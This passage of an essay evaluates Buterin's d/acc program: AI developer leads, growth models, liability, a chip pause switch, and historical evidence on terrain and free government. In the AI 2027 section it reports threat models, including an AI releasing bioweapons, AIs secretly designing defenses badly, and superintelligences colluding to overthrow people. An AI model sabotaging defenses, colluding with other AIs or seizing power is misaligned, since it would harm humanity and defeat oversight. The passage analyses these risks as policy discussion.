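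That government already used its power over the models in 2026, when it issued an export control directive to suspend all access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic later offered newer Mythos models to vetted customers, so the order did not end the program. If another order ended it, Linux users would keep the repairs they had already installed, because the repairs are public, but Linux maintainers would have to look for new flaws without the model.

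## Whether defenses hold if one AI developer pulls far ahead

Vetted defenders had a head start on attackers in 2026 because the companies with the strongest models chose to give them one. Nobody would have that head start if the attacker were one of those companies, or a model that had escaped its company's control.

Buterin wrote in 2025 that the most compelling criticism of d/acc came from people who work on AI safety. They agreed that vaccines, clean air and secure software would be worth building if strong AI were half a century away. But they thought AI might match people in about three years and become superintelligent three years after that. On that timeline, defenses would arrive too late, so governments would also need to slow down the dangerous technology.

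Defenses take a long time to spread. Few buildings had air filters by 2026, and the American government's original plan for replacing vulnerable cryptography ran until 2035. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said he gives some weight to strong AI arriving in five years, some to 50 and some to 500, so he wants people to prepare for all of them. He also thinks slow projects are a way to use the extra time a delay would provide, and that supporters of a delay often neglect to consider what that time is for.

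Even people who expect superintelligence soon think it could take much longer. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025, describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. But according to *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) by MIRI, a research institute known for its warnings about superintelligence, nobody associated with the scenario was more than 95% sure that AI would transform the world within twenty years. A 5% or 10% chance of a longer wait justifies spending something on defenses that are slow to build, but relying on them would be reckless.

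### What the pace of progress means for defenders

In 2024 Buterin lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, from about 10% to 8% or 9%, partly because progress over the previous year had seemed slower than many people expected. Later evidence suggests faster progress. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) noted that the length of the tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling about every seven months. He calculated that at that rate AI could work alone for the equivalent of a whole human career by the mid-2030s, about ten years later. The blog post *The Coming Intelligence Explosion* reports that the most recent doubling took only four months. If every doubling took four months, AI would reach that point in less than six years, around 2031. One fast doubling is weak evidence of a lasting change, but it makes the objection harder to dismiss.

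Wiblin (2026), who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, reviewed the year's evidence in July and stressed the gap between models' performance on well-defined tasks and on complex real-world work, where they still struggled. Researchers were trying to measure this with experiments that included a real café and shop where AI managers had to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

AI can often speed up the design of a defense more easily than its deployment, which is usually messier. It can help write a proof about a program or design a vaccine, but people still have to run the trials, install germicidal lamps and persuade hospitals to replace old equipment. Attackers face similar delays when they need a laboratory, but far fewer when they only need a computer. A sudden advance in AI would therefore leave defenders the least time in software.

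BingX's *Vitalik Buterin says AI vibe coding prototyped the 2030 Ethereum plan* reports that an experimenter used AI to write, within weeks, a version of Ethereum's planned upgrades up to 2030. Buterin said the result came with "massive caveats" and advised developers to put some of the time they save into testing, formal verification and writing several independent versions of the same software. This is sensible advice for defenders generally, but competing companies will be tempted to spend all of that time on new features.

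### How a small lead can grow

A fast pace would be less dangerous if every developer kept up, but Buterin explained in the interview why they might not. If every AI's power grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead gets further ahead.

Suppose two developers start at sizes 2 and 1, where size means everything that helps them grow, such as money, computing power and the quality of their AI. If both grow exponentially at 10% a year (dx/dt = 0.1x), they reach about 5.4 and 2.7 after ten years, so the leader is still twice as large.

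Now suppose that larger developers grow faster, according to the equation dx/dt = 0.1x^1.5. The smaller developer still starts out growing at 10% a year, but the larger one starts at 14%, and both rates rise over time. Under this equation, 1/√x falls by 0.05 every year, so the size after *t* years is:

x(t) = 1 / (1/√x₀ − 0.05t)²

Here x₀ is the starting size. After ten years the leader has reached 1/(0.707 − 0.5)², or about 23, and the follower has reached 1/(1 − 0.5)², or 4.

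| Year | Leader | Follower | Leader's size relative to the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 times |
| 10 | 23 | 4 | 5.8 times |
| 12 | 87 | 6.3 | 14 times |
| 13 | 307 | 8.2 | 38 times |

The follower reaches every size about 5.9 years after the leader, but as growth speeds up, the same delay leaves it further behind in size. Shortly after year 14 the formula gives the leader an infinite size, which is impossible. Real growth would run into limits on energy and materials, and if that happened early, the gap might never become very large.

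The model also gives an estimate of how long defenses would protect the follower. Suppose both developers put the same share of their resources into a conflict, with the leader attacking and the follower defending. If the attacker must commit 3 times as many resources as the defender to win, the follower is safe for about 6 years. At 10 times it is safe for about 11.4 years, at 100 times for 13.5, and at 1,000 times for 14. Further improvements in defense therefore add less and less time.

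Some digital defenses could do better than this. A correct proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind remains correct even if the attacker is a thousand times richer. But an attacker with that much money could look for a weakness in the hardware or pay someone to let them in.

Buterin's worst case is a sudden leap by one developer. The first to discover nanotechnology, or a way to get a hundred times more computing power, could immediately use it to find the next improvements before anyone else. For this reason he doubts the vision he calls "polytheistic AI", in which every country, and perhaps every company and person, has its own AI and none can dominate. He thinks ordinary political theory clearly favors such a world, but he questions whether the competitors would stay "within sight of each other in the race".

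This doubt is a serious problem for d/acc, which depends on several centers of power surviving. The main alternative is a central project. One version, which its supporters call a *pivotal act*, is to build a superintelligence that does one thing to make the world safer and then shuts down. Buterin suggested that it could complete the whole d/acc program and burn the chip factories. People would then get the defenses he wants, but they would have to trust whoever built the superintelligence.

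### Getting ahead without attacking anyone

A leader might be able to dominate through economic growth alone, without breaking through anyone's defenses. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He reasons that once AI and robots can do all kinds of work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Growth would then keep accelerating, and the largest economy would pull away. Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and most economists don't expect advanced AI to speed up growth that much.

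Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about 25% of the world's output, so if the countries producing the other 75% traded with each other, they would be the larger economy and would grow faster. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to pull away from everyone else. The United States and its allies together already have that much, and Davidson thinks the United States could get there alone by leading in AI. He notes that Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and estimates that a similar change would give the United States about 70%.

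Copying is a stronger obstacle, because the leader has to discover new technologies while everyone else can imitate them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with American training methods. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies could earn a lot by teaching German workers to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block many profitable sales, making the country poorer in the short run. Davidson thinks that would take an unusually coordinated effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian rivals. Copying could also become harder if AI systems take over research, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

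Davidson considers it unlikely, but "strikingly plausible", that a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's factories, machines and other productive capital, which has a total value of about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion of this capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson initially estimated that capital would double about once a year soon after AI matched human abilities, and at that rate the company would need more than eight years. He later found faster doubling more plausible, because better software might greatly improve AI before the company began to build.

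Air filters and secure phones don't stop a rival's economy from growing. For a while, defenses would still protect people in the smaller economies from being conquered, infected or hacked. But if those economies fell to 1% of world output, they might struggle to maintain their defenses without parts and software from the leader. The leader might also make its position permanent by claiming resources in space. The spread of technology would do more to prevent this than any defense, so Buterin's proposals for making companies share what they know may matter more here than his list of defenses.

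### The argument over *AI 2027*

In July 2025, Buterin tested d/acc against *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In the worse of its two endings, an AI called Consensus-1 comes to control the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons that spread silently, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours. Drones kill the survivors.

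Buterin expects superhuman AI to take longer, but he accepted the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument. He objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defenses barely improve, even though people cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can install sensors, lamps and filters in buildings.

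Buterin estimated that cleaner air could reduce transmission fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a stronger immune response in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, enough to lower the reproduction number of measles from about 18 to 1. The fourfold estimate is far above what the care-home trials found for ordinary filters and lamps, so it depends on AI producing and installing much better ones. But the defenses don't have to work perfectly for Buterin's argument to hold. An AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might be enough to deter it.

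He named three conditions for these defenses to work:

- Local authorities, and not the leading AI, run physical security.
- The leading AI can't immediately disable everyone's defenses by hacking them.
- It doesn't control public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He expects developers to find nearly all the important security flaws in a program before releasing it if the best tools for finding them are openly available. He adds that if 100 million superintelligent AI copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed can't produce secure code, they must be less powerful than the scenario assumes. To counter AI persuasion, he wants people to have an AI on their own device that is loyal to them and points out manipulation. He would start with politicians, civil servants and key programmers because giving one to everybody would take too long.

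In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) objects that nobody in the scenario's worse ending knows how to make an AI loyal to anyone. He argues that because companies are racing, the second strongest AI is probably untrustworthy too. He also expects the strongest companies to buy, partner with or crush their rivals. He thinks a six-month lead is probably too large for a trustworthy AI to overcome, and would be more optimistic if several companies stayed within three months of each other. Even then, he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than three months.

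In the growth model, a six-month lead could be harmless at one time and decisive at another. Ten years before the point where the formula breaks down, that lead makes the leader about 10% larger than the follower. Three months before that point, it makes the leader nine times larger. In the discussion, Davidson was less worried because factories and weapons would still take years to build, so a company six months behind would have time to respond. His reply is more convincing for robot armies than for hacking or persuasion, which need much less construction.

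Evidence from 2026 suggests that leads are short but not negligible. OpenAI followed Anthropic's restricted security model within a week, but Anthropic expected many other companies to need 6 to 12 months to catch up. If Kokotajlo is right about six months, a lead of that length would be too long for defenses to hold during very fast growth.

The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a different problem in the comments on Kokotajlo's post. The best AIs will be designing the defenses, and if they are working together against people, they could secretly design them badly. Davidson suggested asking human experts to list the 50 most promising defenses and comparing their list with the AI's. A good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on how to interpret such an omission. As an example, he said that OpenAI could do more to stop its own leaders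 from gaining too much power, but few people treat its failure to do so as proof of bad intentions.

Having many AIs might not help if they cooperate with each other. The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that several untrustworthy superintelligences would probably join forces to overthrow people and divide the gains. Davidson answered that any one of them could report the others in return for a reward, and that people could use courts and contracts to make their promises believable. Finnveden agreed that such deals were worth trying, but thought there was a less than 50% chance that people would offer enough. This is a serious difficulty for d/acc, because many separate AIs could still act as one side against people.

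Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, doubted that anyone would build the defenses early. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions caused by other AIs. Kokotajlo asked Buterin to write a scenario with a page on the preparations and several more on how the dangerous AIs fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the loyal AIs before the leader can interfere. A reader, shanzson, wrote a scenario inspired by Buterin's reply.

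Kokotajlo and Buterin both think it would be dangerous to build one dominant AI and hope that it is trustworthy, and Kokotajlo wants countries to regulate advanced AI together. Buterin concedes that defense is unrealistic if one developer gets very far ahead and nobody else comes close to keeping up. They still disagree about whether a trustworthy AI can stay close to the most advanced one, which slower progress would make more likely. Buterin wrote that superintelligence would be less dangerous in ten years than in three, and less dangerous still in thirty.

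### Liability and a switch for the world's chips

Buterin's mildest method of reducing the danger is legal liability. He prefers it to detailed rules about AI models because such rules go out of date. For example, the California bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, but by the time Buterin wrote about it in January 2025, DeepSeek had trained a model about as good as the best ones for about $6 million.

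He would hold users liable first, because they decide what an AI does. A user who might have to pay damages will prefer a tool that follows instructions to an agent that pursues its own goals. Many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so he would also consider liability for the companies that offer AI as a service, the companies that develop it, and the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. He thinks holding these owners liable suits d/acc especially well, because it rewards good security. He would require developers who keep control of a model to use some of that control to protect the public, and would ask less of those who give up control, for instance by publishing the model.

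Liability has little effect on armed forces, which Buterin considers the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. It is also weak against the worst outcomes, because no court could make anyone pay if an AI took over a country. A company's lawyers would worry mostly about smaller accidents, so liability reduces the largest risks only if the precautions against small accidents also work against large ones.

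His fallback is the one- or two-year cut of 90 to 99 percent in the world's computing power. To make this possible, he suggests building a security chip into all industrial AI hardware, but not laptops or phones. The hardware would stop working unless it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. The same signatures would work for every machine, so nobody could keep one data center running without keeping them all running. An ordinary legal shutdown, by contrast, would leave room for exemptions, and governments would probably exempt their own armed forces.

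In the window model, delaying the attack by two years while the defense still arrives in 2040 reduces the risk from 18.1% to 14.8%. Buterin expects a larger benefit, because he thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacent work. Even if people worked only five times as fast as usual, they could do ten years of defensive work in a two-year pause.

However, defenders use the same chips. AI found more than 100,000 software flaws for Anthropic's partners within a few months in 2026, and a switch that turns off nearly all industrial AI hardware would stop most of that work. Exempting defenders would defeat the switch's purpose, since an army could claim to be a defender. A pause would therefore help most with defenses that depend on people and factories, such as installing air filters, storing food and replacing old cryptography.

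Giving three international bodies a switch for most of the world's AI looks centralized, but the design limits what they can do with it. They could stop the machines but not decide what anyone computes, and their own member states would lose computing power too, so the switch would be a poor tool for getting ahead. It could still be a good tool for blackmail, because any one of the three could stop everything by refusing to sign. A worldwide shutdown could also happen by accident, with a chance of about 14% a year if each body missed one weekly signature in a thousand. Requiring only two of the three signatures would reduce both risks, but then starting a pause would take two bodies instead of one.

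The switch would also need strong governments to make every chip manufacturer include the lock, inspect data centers and deal with the chips that people already own. A country that makes its own chips could leave the lock out. Still, the switch is much less intrusive than Bostrom's preventive policing, because inspectors would watch large data centers instead of everyone. It also treats countries equally. Buterin contrasts it with former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win a decisive lead and then more or less force China to accept limits.

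In all nine versions of a poll that Buterin ran in 2023, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay to a monopoly, which fits this preference for equal limits. But respondents had to assume that the technology was too dangerous to release to everyone, so they couldn't vote for releasing it. The question, as he describes it, also left out who would enforce the delay. An authority strong enough to stop every country for ten years might resemble the monopolies that respondents rejected. The polls therefore give some support to a short pause that applies to everyone, but little evidence about whether people would accept the inspectors.

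Buterin doesn't assume that countries will agree easily. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Warns of the Catastrophic Potential of Superintelligent AI* (2025) reports his warning in August 2025 that humanity is not good enough at aligning its values to ensure that superintelligence benefits everyone. A pause requires much less agreement, since countries with very different values can all want to avoid losing control. By then he also favored a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and he insisted that it cover armed forces because a pause that left only military AI advancing might increase the danger.

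He calls both liability and the pause temporary. He expects laptops to match today's supercomputers in about five years, and requiring weekly signatures would not control that many laptops. The pause is useful only if people have something better in place when it ends.

### Merging people with AI

Buterin also wants to have a different kind of superintelligence in place, created by merging people with AI. Even if AI never attacks anyone and no dictator controls it, he expects people to lose their influence over the future, because groups that leave every decision to machines will outcompete groups that don't. The merger would be gradual, starting with keyboards and moving on to eye tracking and then brain-computer interfaces. He thinks these devices should be open source, since a company that controls their software could read users' minds.

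Buterin also hopes that work on brain-computer interfaces will change the politics of AI, because the companies and investors involved would have a commercial reason to argue against AI that acts independently of people. In early 2026 he still described his approach as "choosing a positive direction rather than embracing undifferentiated acceleration", according to HODL FM. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), an interview from May, covers "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe and help them work together without taking away their freedom.

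In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin told Buterin that merging humans with AI seemed like a false hope. Dangerous AI might arrive within five or ten years, and he expected brain-computer interfaces to take longer. He also doubted that people would contribute anything to the combination, comparing it to building an airplane around a bird to fly from New York to London as fast as possible. The competition that pushes companies and countries to adopt AI would also push them to remove the slow human part.

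Buterin answered that intelligence is different from flight. Flying fast is easy to define, but success in human society often depends on politics, deception and understanding other people, which evolution has prepared human brains for. AI developers also train their models on huge amounts of human text and video, so in his view they are already building the airplane around the bird. This suggests that human thinking contains something useful, but the human may become unnecessary once a model has learned from that thinking.

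He conceded that competition could eventually remove the human part even if it is useful at first. Wiblin concluded that merging would work only if someone could ban AI that operates without people. Such a ban would be much harder than a two-year pause, because it would have to last and eventually cover laptops.

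## Whether easy defense favors free government

If defenses hold and no AI developer pulls far ahead, d/acc should make the world freer as well as safer. Buterin argued in 2025 that decentralized, democratic and liberal governments do best where defense is easy. Where defense is hard, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest. This claim makes d/acc a political program, because without it someone could want protective technology and have no opinion about who should govern.

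### Mountains, seas and the steppe

Buterin's evidence is mostly geographic, since mountains and seas protected people long before anyone set out to build defensive technology. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he cited Switzerland, a relatively liberal country whose mountains helped to keep the Nazis out for about four years while they controlled the land around it. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, where people lived beyond the reach of the valley kingdoms, as James C. Scott argued in *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009). He borrows the historian Sarah Paine's contrast between maritime and continental powers, in which an island such as Britain could value freedom, trade and foreigners, while people on the open Mongolian steppe had to "conquer or be conquered".

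The argument seems to be that people who don't fear invasion have less reason to accept a strong ruler with a large army, and that without that army, the ruler has trouble forcing them to obey. If they can also defend themselves or move away, they can refuse the ruler's demands, and the ruler has to bargain.

Ancient China partly supports the idea that easy defense favors free government. During the Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mozi helped small states defend their walled cities. Siege methods improved, and by 221 BC the state of Qin had conquered all its main rivals, so the loss of easy defense ended in rule by the strongest. Easy defense had kept several states in existence, but kings ruled those states too, and their subjects were not free.

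The Swiss example has a similar problem. The mountains may have given the Swiss time to develop a democracy, but they also protected oligarchies. In the 18th century a small group of families ruled Bern, and several cantons ruled subject territories whose people had no say in government. A French invasion ended this in 1798, despite the mountains. The modern federal state dates from 1848, after a short civil war, and women could not vote in national elections until 1971. The mountains were also not the only reason Germany did not invade in the Second World War. Switzerland mobilized several hundred thousand soldiers, sold Germany arms and let German coal trains cross the Alps to Italy.

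### Did people flee to the hills?

Scott's account of Zomia is the most ambitious of the historical cases. Valley kingdoms wanted people to grow rice, pay taxes and fight. According to Delalande's review, *Zomia, Land Without State* (2013), Scott thinks the mountains served as a refuge from these demands for two thousand years. He interprets much of hill life as protection against the state. For example, hill farmers cleared new fields every few years, which made their harvests hard to tax.

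In *Zomia reconsidered* (2010), the historian Victor Lieberman agreed with Scott that hill peoples had shaped their own societies in response to the kingdoms, but disputed much of the rest of his argument. He found little evidence that many people had fled uphill, except perhaps in central Vietnam, and objected that Scott had made little use of Burmese-language sources. He also pointed to Borneo, where highlanders moved their fields and spoke many languages without any predatory kingdom nearby, so this way of life need not be a defense against states.

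Buterin could accept all of this. Even if the hill peoples' ancestors had always lived there, the terrain could have kept the kings out. A greater difficulty for him is that the mountains did not protect hill groups from each other. Lieberman's article, *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), notes that they raided one another for slaves, sold some captives to the lowlands and kept a great many themselves. It also cites research on very high levels of violence in societies without states.

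### Terrain and government around the world

Comparisons of many countries are more useful than a few famous cases, which can support almost any theory. *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* covers 111 countries outside Europe and finds that those where states developed early tend to be more autocratic today. The proposed explanation is that established states were an obstacle to European settlers and their institutions, so some of the places best able to resist outsiders kept their autocrats. The finding therefore supports Scott's view of states less than it first seems to.

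Mountains do not seem to help much either. *Modalities of Geography* (2022), a chapter in a book by the political scientist John Gerring and colleagues, tests mountains and islands worldwide and finds only weak links with democracy. Jimenez-Ayora and Ulubasoglu (2015) studied 187 countries and found that rugged ones tended to have weaker states, poorer rule of law and more civil violence. They think rugged terrain makes it harder for groups within a country to cooperate.

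Opinion surveys also give some evidence against Buterin's theory. Berkessel (2025), in *Rugged terrain and rigid hierarchy*, combined maps with answers from 156,658 people in 78 countries. Support for military rule and for a strong leader who bypasses democratic processes was higher in more rugged countries, even after adjusting for economic differences. The surveys measure what people say they want, which may differ from how they are governed, and a correlation can't show that the terrain caused these attitudes.

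The link between mountains and civil war is better known. The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin estimated in 2003 that a typical country with mountains on about half its land had a 13% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, compared with 6.5% for a similar country without mountains. Mountains shelter small bands of rebels from a larger army, which is the advantage Buterin admires. *Beyond Elevation* criticizes studies of this kind for measuring terrain with one figure per country, which can't show whether the rebels were actually in the mountains.

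Rebels who win may also govern badly. *Critical Junctures* (Wantchékon and García-Ponce, 2014) compared African countries whose independence movements had fought in the countryside with those that had relied on urban protest. After 1990, the countries with a history of rural insurgency scored about 0.2 lower on a democracy scale from 0 to 1. Rough terrain made such insurgencies more likely, and Wantchékon and García-Ponce used this to argue that the insurgencies caused the difference. They think protesters learned to compromise, while armed movements learned to exclude their opponents.

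One of their examples is a party that fought a guerrilla war in the forests of Guinea-Bissau but organized peacefully in Cape Verde. They attribute the choice to Cape Verde's flat terrain, though several of its islands are steep volcanoes. The lack of forest cover and a friendly land border may explain it better. Either way, terrain that helps people resist a government also makes armed resistance easier, and the winners may keep their guns afterward.

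### Islands and harbors

Islands are better evidence for Buterin. Veenendaal (2020), in *Islands of democracy*, reports that, with few exceptions, both rich and poor island jurisdictions have democratic institutions. In 2020 Freedom House, which rates political rights and civil liberties, did not class any of Africa's five smallest island states as "not free". But scholars disagree about whether the cause is isolation, colonial history or small size. Congdon Fors (2007), in *Island Status, Country Size and Institutional Quality in Former Colonies*, found that smaller countries tended to have better institutions. If size is the cause, islands support the "decentralized" part of d/acc more than the "defensive" part. Cuba is an exception. It is a one-party state, and the sea has helped protect its government from a much stronger neighbor.

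The strongest geographic evidence comes from *The Deep Roots of Modern Democracy*, in which Gerring, Apfeld and colleagues found that distance from the nearest natural harbor accounts for about a third of the variation in democracy in the modern era. They estimated where natural harbors lie from how jagged the coast is, because counting ports might only show where prosperous countries had built them.

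Their explanation supports several steps of Buterin's argument. Countries that defend themselves with ships need smaller standing armies, and a navy is of little use for controlling people inland. Harbors also make it easy to leave, so rulers who depend on their subjects and merchants have to offer them something. *Harbors and Democracy* (Gerring, Wig and colleagues, 2018) quotes a ruler in Sumatra who complained in 1747 that subjects could easily find a lord, while lords struggled to find subjects. In eighth-century China, an official warned that merchants had abandoned the port of Guangzhou for a rival because of how officials had treated them.

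But a harbor also makes a place easier for enemies to reach. Gerring and colleagues found that European ancestry accounts for about two-fifths of the variation in democracy, and Europeans settled most easily where they could land. Where they were a majority, they set up representative government for themselves. Colonization also destroyed many existing forms of direct democracy. So the best geographic predictor of democracy measures how open a place is more than how safe it is.

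Buterin partly anticipated this in 2023, when he suggested that the ideal is a place where voluntary trade is easy and invasion is hard. Mountains make both difficult. The choice of technologies therefore matters, because if a community can survive a siege but can't easily trade or move away, it is safe but its rulers don't face the pressure that trade and the ability to leave would create.

On the steppe, by contrast, some people had bargaining power even though nothing protected their neighbors from attack. Herders could take their animals and leave an unpopular chief, and a new khan usually needed the support of an assembly of nobles.

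### Castles and the unit of defense

A medieval castle was excellent defensive technology, since a few dozen people could hold one against a much larger army. Buterin says that d/acc means defense like that of Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism", but his general claim about easy defense gives no reason to exclude castles.

Suppose a lord spends 100 silver coins on a castle that would cost a king 1,000 to capture. Peasants who want to overthrow the lord would also have to get past its walls, and they may have only 20 coins between them. Meanwhile, his soldiers can easily enter their cottages. The castle therefore makes it easy for the lord to defend himself and nearly impossible for everyone around him to resist him.

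During England's civil war of 1138 to 1153, barons built castles without royal permission. A monk in Peterborough wrote that they forced local people to work on the castles, then filled them with wicked men who tortured villagers for money. Henry II tore down many of these castles after he became king, and the villagers were probably better off under a stronger central government. Forts can also restrict movement. Gerring, Wig and colleagues point out that officials with a single fort at a river mouth can tax every boat and stop dissidents or slaves from leaving, which is much harder on an open coast.

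Whether easy defense favors freedom depends on who is defended. A locked phone protects one person. Food stores and batteries protect a village, including whoever decides how to share them out. Good security helps a company keep out criminals, but also hide its conduct from customers and regulators. A missile shield protects a state, whether or not its people chose the government.

Defending a community can leave some of its members worse off if the danger comes from inside it. In 1957 President Eisenhower sent soldiers to Little Rock, Arkansas, so that nine Black students could attend a school the state's governor had tried to keep them out of. If Arkansas had been impossible to enter by force, the soldiers could not have protected the students. Supporters of d/acc can reply that they want to protect individuals as well as communities, but technology that protects a community doesn't automatically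 protect the individuals in it. People in a well-defended community still need a way to leave or to vote out its rulers.

### Orwell's rival explanation

Orwell gave a different explanation in *You and the Atom Bomb*, published in October 1945, two months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He argued that despotism tends to prevail when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that ordinary people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He called tanks, battleships and bombers tyrannical weapons, and rifles, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. The musket helped the American and French revolutions succeed because people could make it almost anywhere.

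Orwell focused on who could afford a weapon, while Buterin focuses on whether technology helps the attacker or the defender. Their rules lead to the same conclusion about some technologies and conflicting conclusions about others.

| Technology | Orwell's rule | Buterin's claim about easy defense |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, helps defenders (encryption) | Ordinary people gain | Free government gains |
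| Cheap, helps attackers (a rifle in an ambush) | Ordinary people gain | Disorder, then rule by the strongest |
| Expensive, helps defenders (a missile shield) | Large states gain | Free government gains |
| Expensive, helps attackers (a bomber fleet) | Large states gain | Rule by the strongest |

Castles, like missile shields, fit Orwell's argument better, and so does the later history of fortification. In the 15th century, kings with heavy cannon could break open many older castles, which weakened the lords. Engineers responded with low, thick fortresses that were hard to destroy. These made defense strong again, but they were so expensive that mostly princes and rich cities could build them, not villagers.

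Switzerland fits both explanations, so it doesn't settle the question. The Swiss had mountains, and they also beat armored knights in the 14th century with infantry who carried relatively cheap weapons.

Orwell's rule fails in some cases too. English archers had longbows for centuries but remained under a monarchy, and the Peasants' Revolt of 1381 failed. Dictators' militias have used cheap automatic rifles, as have their opponents. Orwell also feared that the atomic bomb would leave two or three great powers ruling the world, with no hope for the people under them. But the United States, Britain and France all built the bomb and remained democracies, and most colonies became independent within about thirty years, some of them after guerrilla wars with cheap weapons.

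His essay is more convincing about governments that nobody can invade. He imagined a state that was "unconquerable" and in a permanent "cold war" with its neighbors, and asked what kind of society would develop inside it. North Korea is close to such a state. Its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous, so its government is secure, but its people have none of the freedom one would expect from Buterin's argument.

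Orwell also saw a danger in cheap weapons. If the bomb had been as easy to make as a bicycle, he thought it might have ended the centralized police state, but it might also have plunged the world "back into barbarism". Bostrom's imagined history of easy nuclear explosions is similar. Buterin's attention to attack and defense is most useful here. He told 80,000 Hours that Ukraine, without a real navy, had cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. By Orwell's standard this is hopeful. Buterin is more cautious, because people who develop weapons for a cause they support can't control who uses them in the next war.

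### Filters, vaccines and encryption

Air filters, one of d/acc's own technologies, easily pass both tests because they are fairly cheap and useless for attack. But they don't give anyone the power to resist a government. Their political benefit comes from the first step in Buterin's argument, that if fewer people fear an epidemic, fewer will accept emergency powers to stop it. That benefit depends on filters preventing many more infections than they did in the care-home trials.

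For vaccines, the answer depends more on Orwell's question of who can make them. A vaccine that only a few specialized factories can make resembles Orwell's battleships. The machine that Buterin wants in every village would be more like a musket, and it might also be usable as a weapon.

Encryption fits both accounts best. It costs almost nothing to copy, protects individuals, and is extremely hard to break if the mathematics holds. It also protects dictators' messages, but rulers could already afford guards and couriers, so ordinary people gain more from it. Orwell, however, wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". In 2026, companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography using some of the most advanced AI models in the world. If breaking encryption requires such models, it will remain cheap to use, but only a few companies and governments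 will be able to break it.

Encryption could still limit what a government can do. Suppose it costs the police $10,000 to break into a phone. Reading the messages of 100 suspects would cost $1 million, but reading those of a million citizens would cost $10 billion. The cost of getting messages matters more now that AI makes it much cheaper to interpret them.

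## How lasting defense could fix the distribution of power

A country that nobody can invade is more likely to last, whether it is free, like Switzerland, or a dictatorship, like North Korea. If d/acc made attack nearly hopeless everywhere, every existing power would have a good chance of keeping what it held at that moment, including anything it had recently taken by force.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a general version of this argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay about whether events this century could still matter in the very distant future. If defending territory and resources became much easier than conquering them, and stayed that way, even fairly weak powers could hold out against stronger ones. Conquest would no longer redraw the political map, as it has throughout history, so the share each power held at the start would matter far more.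 He leaves open whether this would be good or bad overall.

### What it takes to lock something in

*AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes are likely, and MacAskill adopts this definition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people do. The report's definition applies to one feature of the world at a time, such as which country is dominant.

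MacAskill imagines that either the United States or China becomes the hegemon after superintelligence is built. The winner's government might look completely different a thousand years later, but which country won could still affect how good the distant future is. He also sees no sharp line between lock-in and the ordinary way earlier events limit later ones, so he prefers to ask whether an effect could easily have gone the other way, whether it would last for a large part of civilization's future, and whether people can predict if it makes that future better or worse.

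A balance of power could easily meet the first two of those conditions. Which country leads when conquest stops working might depend on one company having a good year, and that country's lead might then last as long as the balance did. Predicting whether the result would be good is harder, because it depends on which country leads.

No empire has lasted forever, but MacAskill argues that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably but always comes to rest. Rulers have lost control because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, new inventions upset their plans or foreigners attacked. He thinks advanced AI could weaken all of these causes within a few decades. He is not confident that it will, but he expects the range of possible futures, measured by how good they would be, to narrow by about a third this century. That estimate covers every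 kind of lock-in as well as human extinction, so it is weak evidence about defense in particular.

Some people who take lock-in seriously have doubted how well anyone has supported it. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but his Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* lists lock-in among the weakest parts of that case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That longer report argues the case more carefully, but nobody can test a claim about stability over millions of years.

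### Why the starting date matters

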